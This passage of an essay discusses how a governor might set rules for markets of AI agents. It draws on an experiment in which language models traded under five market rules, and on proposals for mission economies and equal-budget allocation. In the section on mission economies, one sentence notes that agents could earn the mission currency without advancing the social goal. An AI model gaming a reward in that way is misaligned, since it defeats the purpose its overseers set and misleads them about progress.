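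A small experiment of this kind shows how much rules can matter. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, had language models trade in a market with four buyers and four sellers, each able to trade one unit per period. The unit was worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the four buyers and cost the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible result is three trades between the three keenest buyers and the three cheapest sellers. These would produce a total gain of

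(100 + 90 + 70) − (30 + 45 + 65) = 120.

Chupilkin kept these values and the basic instructions constant and changed only the rules of trade:

- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers set prices and buyers accept one or pass.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers set prices and sellers accept one or pass.
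- In a continuous double auction, agents arrive in random order and can accept an existing offer, make a new one or pass.
- In bilateral bargaining, random pairs make one proposal each.

Every market contained only one kind of model, and each combination of model and rule ran in ten markets of five periods. The table gives the average number of trades and the percentage of the possible gain that the agents achieved.

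| Rule | Trades | All models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 2.55 | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Posted offer | 1.52 | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bid | 1.41 | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Double auction | 2.42 | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Bargaining | 1.91 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

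All five rules respect property, voluntary exchange and agreements, yet their average results range from 56.4 to 88.6 per cent. A governor who follows principles as general as Fernández-Villaverde's therefore still has important choices to make. The call market, which had the best average result, is also simple, but it relies on a central program to match traders.

The rules also changed how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers received 83.7 per cent when sellers set the prices, and 14.3 per cent when buyers set them. The side that set prices tended to make generous offers to get them accepted. A governor that let sellers set prices to help them would have reduced their share.

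Prices were a poor guide to total welfare. In a competitive equilibrium, the price would be between 65 and 70. Of the five rules, bargaining produced prices closest to this range but the smallest total gain, because many worthwhile trades never took place. A governor that monitored only the prices of completed trades would have chosen bargaining.

These results show that a governor can change a population's outcomes without changing its members' preferences. They provide little evidence about adaptation, because the models had only five periods in which to learn from earlier results, and nobody trained them to profit from a rule. The results also come from only one set of values and costs.

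### How small the tested populations are

The same limits apply to most of the evidence. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a population of agents counts as a society if it has four properties: its agents pursue their own objectives, are subject to shared rules, make their own decisions, and interact over time in large numbers. According to the paper, no existing system has all four.

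One simulation had 10,000 language-model agents, but the agents had cooperative goals and the designers fixed the rules. Economic experiments give agents competing goals but usually involve very few of them, as in the Cournot market with two firms. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large and open-ended, but outsiders can't tell how much users direct the agents or what goals the agents have.

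The definition is open to dispute, and researchers can still learn something about markets from one with eight agents. But there is a theoretical reason to be cautious about applying results from small economies to large ones. Ackerman describes a 1992 result by the mathematician Donald Saari, who showed that an economy can be unstable even if every smaller economy made from a subset of its goods is stable. Adding one more good could be enough to destabilise a stable economy. A governor that tested a rule separately in the markets for computing time, data and software tools would not know whether the rule worked once agents traded all three.

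### When newer models replace the population

Chupilkin's experiment also suggests what can happen when operators switch models. GPT-5 agents achieved 89.1 per cent of the possible gain in the double auction and 57.1 per cent in bargaining, so a governor whose agents all ran on GPT-5 would prefer the double auction. If operators then switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the double auction would deliver 35.2 per cent and bargaining 81.0 per cent. The governor's original choice would then be much worse than bargaining, even though the governor's target and the traders' costs and values had stayed the same.

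One response is to choose the rule with the best worst case. The call market's lowest score across the four models is 63.8, while the other rules' lowest scores range from 33.2 to 54.8. The call market is therefore the safest choice, although it is not the best rule for Claude Sonnet. But all four models are old, and a newer one could have a different weakness. Each market in the experiment also contained only one model, whereas a real population would include several.

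A governor that steers by feedback would notice the change and could adjust, but it would have to wait for the new agents to learn. Suppose operators replace every agent after 10,000 rounds. The rough formula for mean-field steering, applied to each generation separately, then gives a bound on the average shortfall that never falls below about 0.1, ignoring constants.

Replacing agents can even change what a target measures. Suppose one operator's agent has 100 coins and another's has 300. Equality is 0.5 on the AI Economist's scale. If the richer operator then replaces its agent with three that hold 100 coins each, equality rises to 1, although neither operator has gained or lost coins. A governor that cares about people should therefore measure equality between people or operators, which also makes the target less sensitive to changes of model.

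### Economies built around a chosen goal

Some researchers want to design an agent economy before one forms by itself. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked markets where AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy can arise by design or by accident, and can be more or less separate from the human economy. Without intervention, they expect one to arise by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They fear that a sudden failure could then spread to people, and cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading is thought to have set off a sharp fall in the stock market.

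They propose "mission economies", in which agents earn a special currency for progress towards a social goal, such as slowing climate change. They suggest AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people because their motives are simpler and more predictable. The differences between models in Chupilkin's markets give some reason to doubt this.

Tomašev and colleagues also review criticisms of missions in human economies. Governments may define a complex problem too narrowly, favour particular solutions in advance, or harm one goal while pursuing another. Agents could make an overly narrow definition more harmful by finding ways to earn the currency without helping the mission.

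The other proposal is to give every user an equal budget and let the users' agents bid for shared resources, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The goal is for no user to prefer another's purchases and leftover tokens to their own. Suppose each user has 100 tokens, computing slots cost 10 and access to a dataset costs 20. One user's agent buys ten slots and another's buys access to five datasets. Each user could have afforded what the other bought, so neither has reason to envy the other if their agents chose well.

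This reasoning holds at any prices, as long as everyone faces the same prices and can buy what they want at them. The governor therefore doesn't need to know which equilibrium the market will reach. It gives up control over the exact outcome and aims instead for a property that every equilibrium shares, which is a more realistic target than a particular price or level of output.

This approach still depends on agents that choose well for their users. Tomašev and colleagues point out that more capable agents may bid more effectively, so equal budgets may not produce equal results. Users could also gain by opening extra accounts, as they could under some taxes and auctions. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through an iris scan or confirmation by other verified people.
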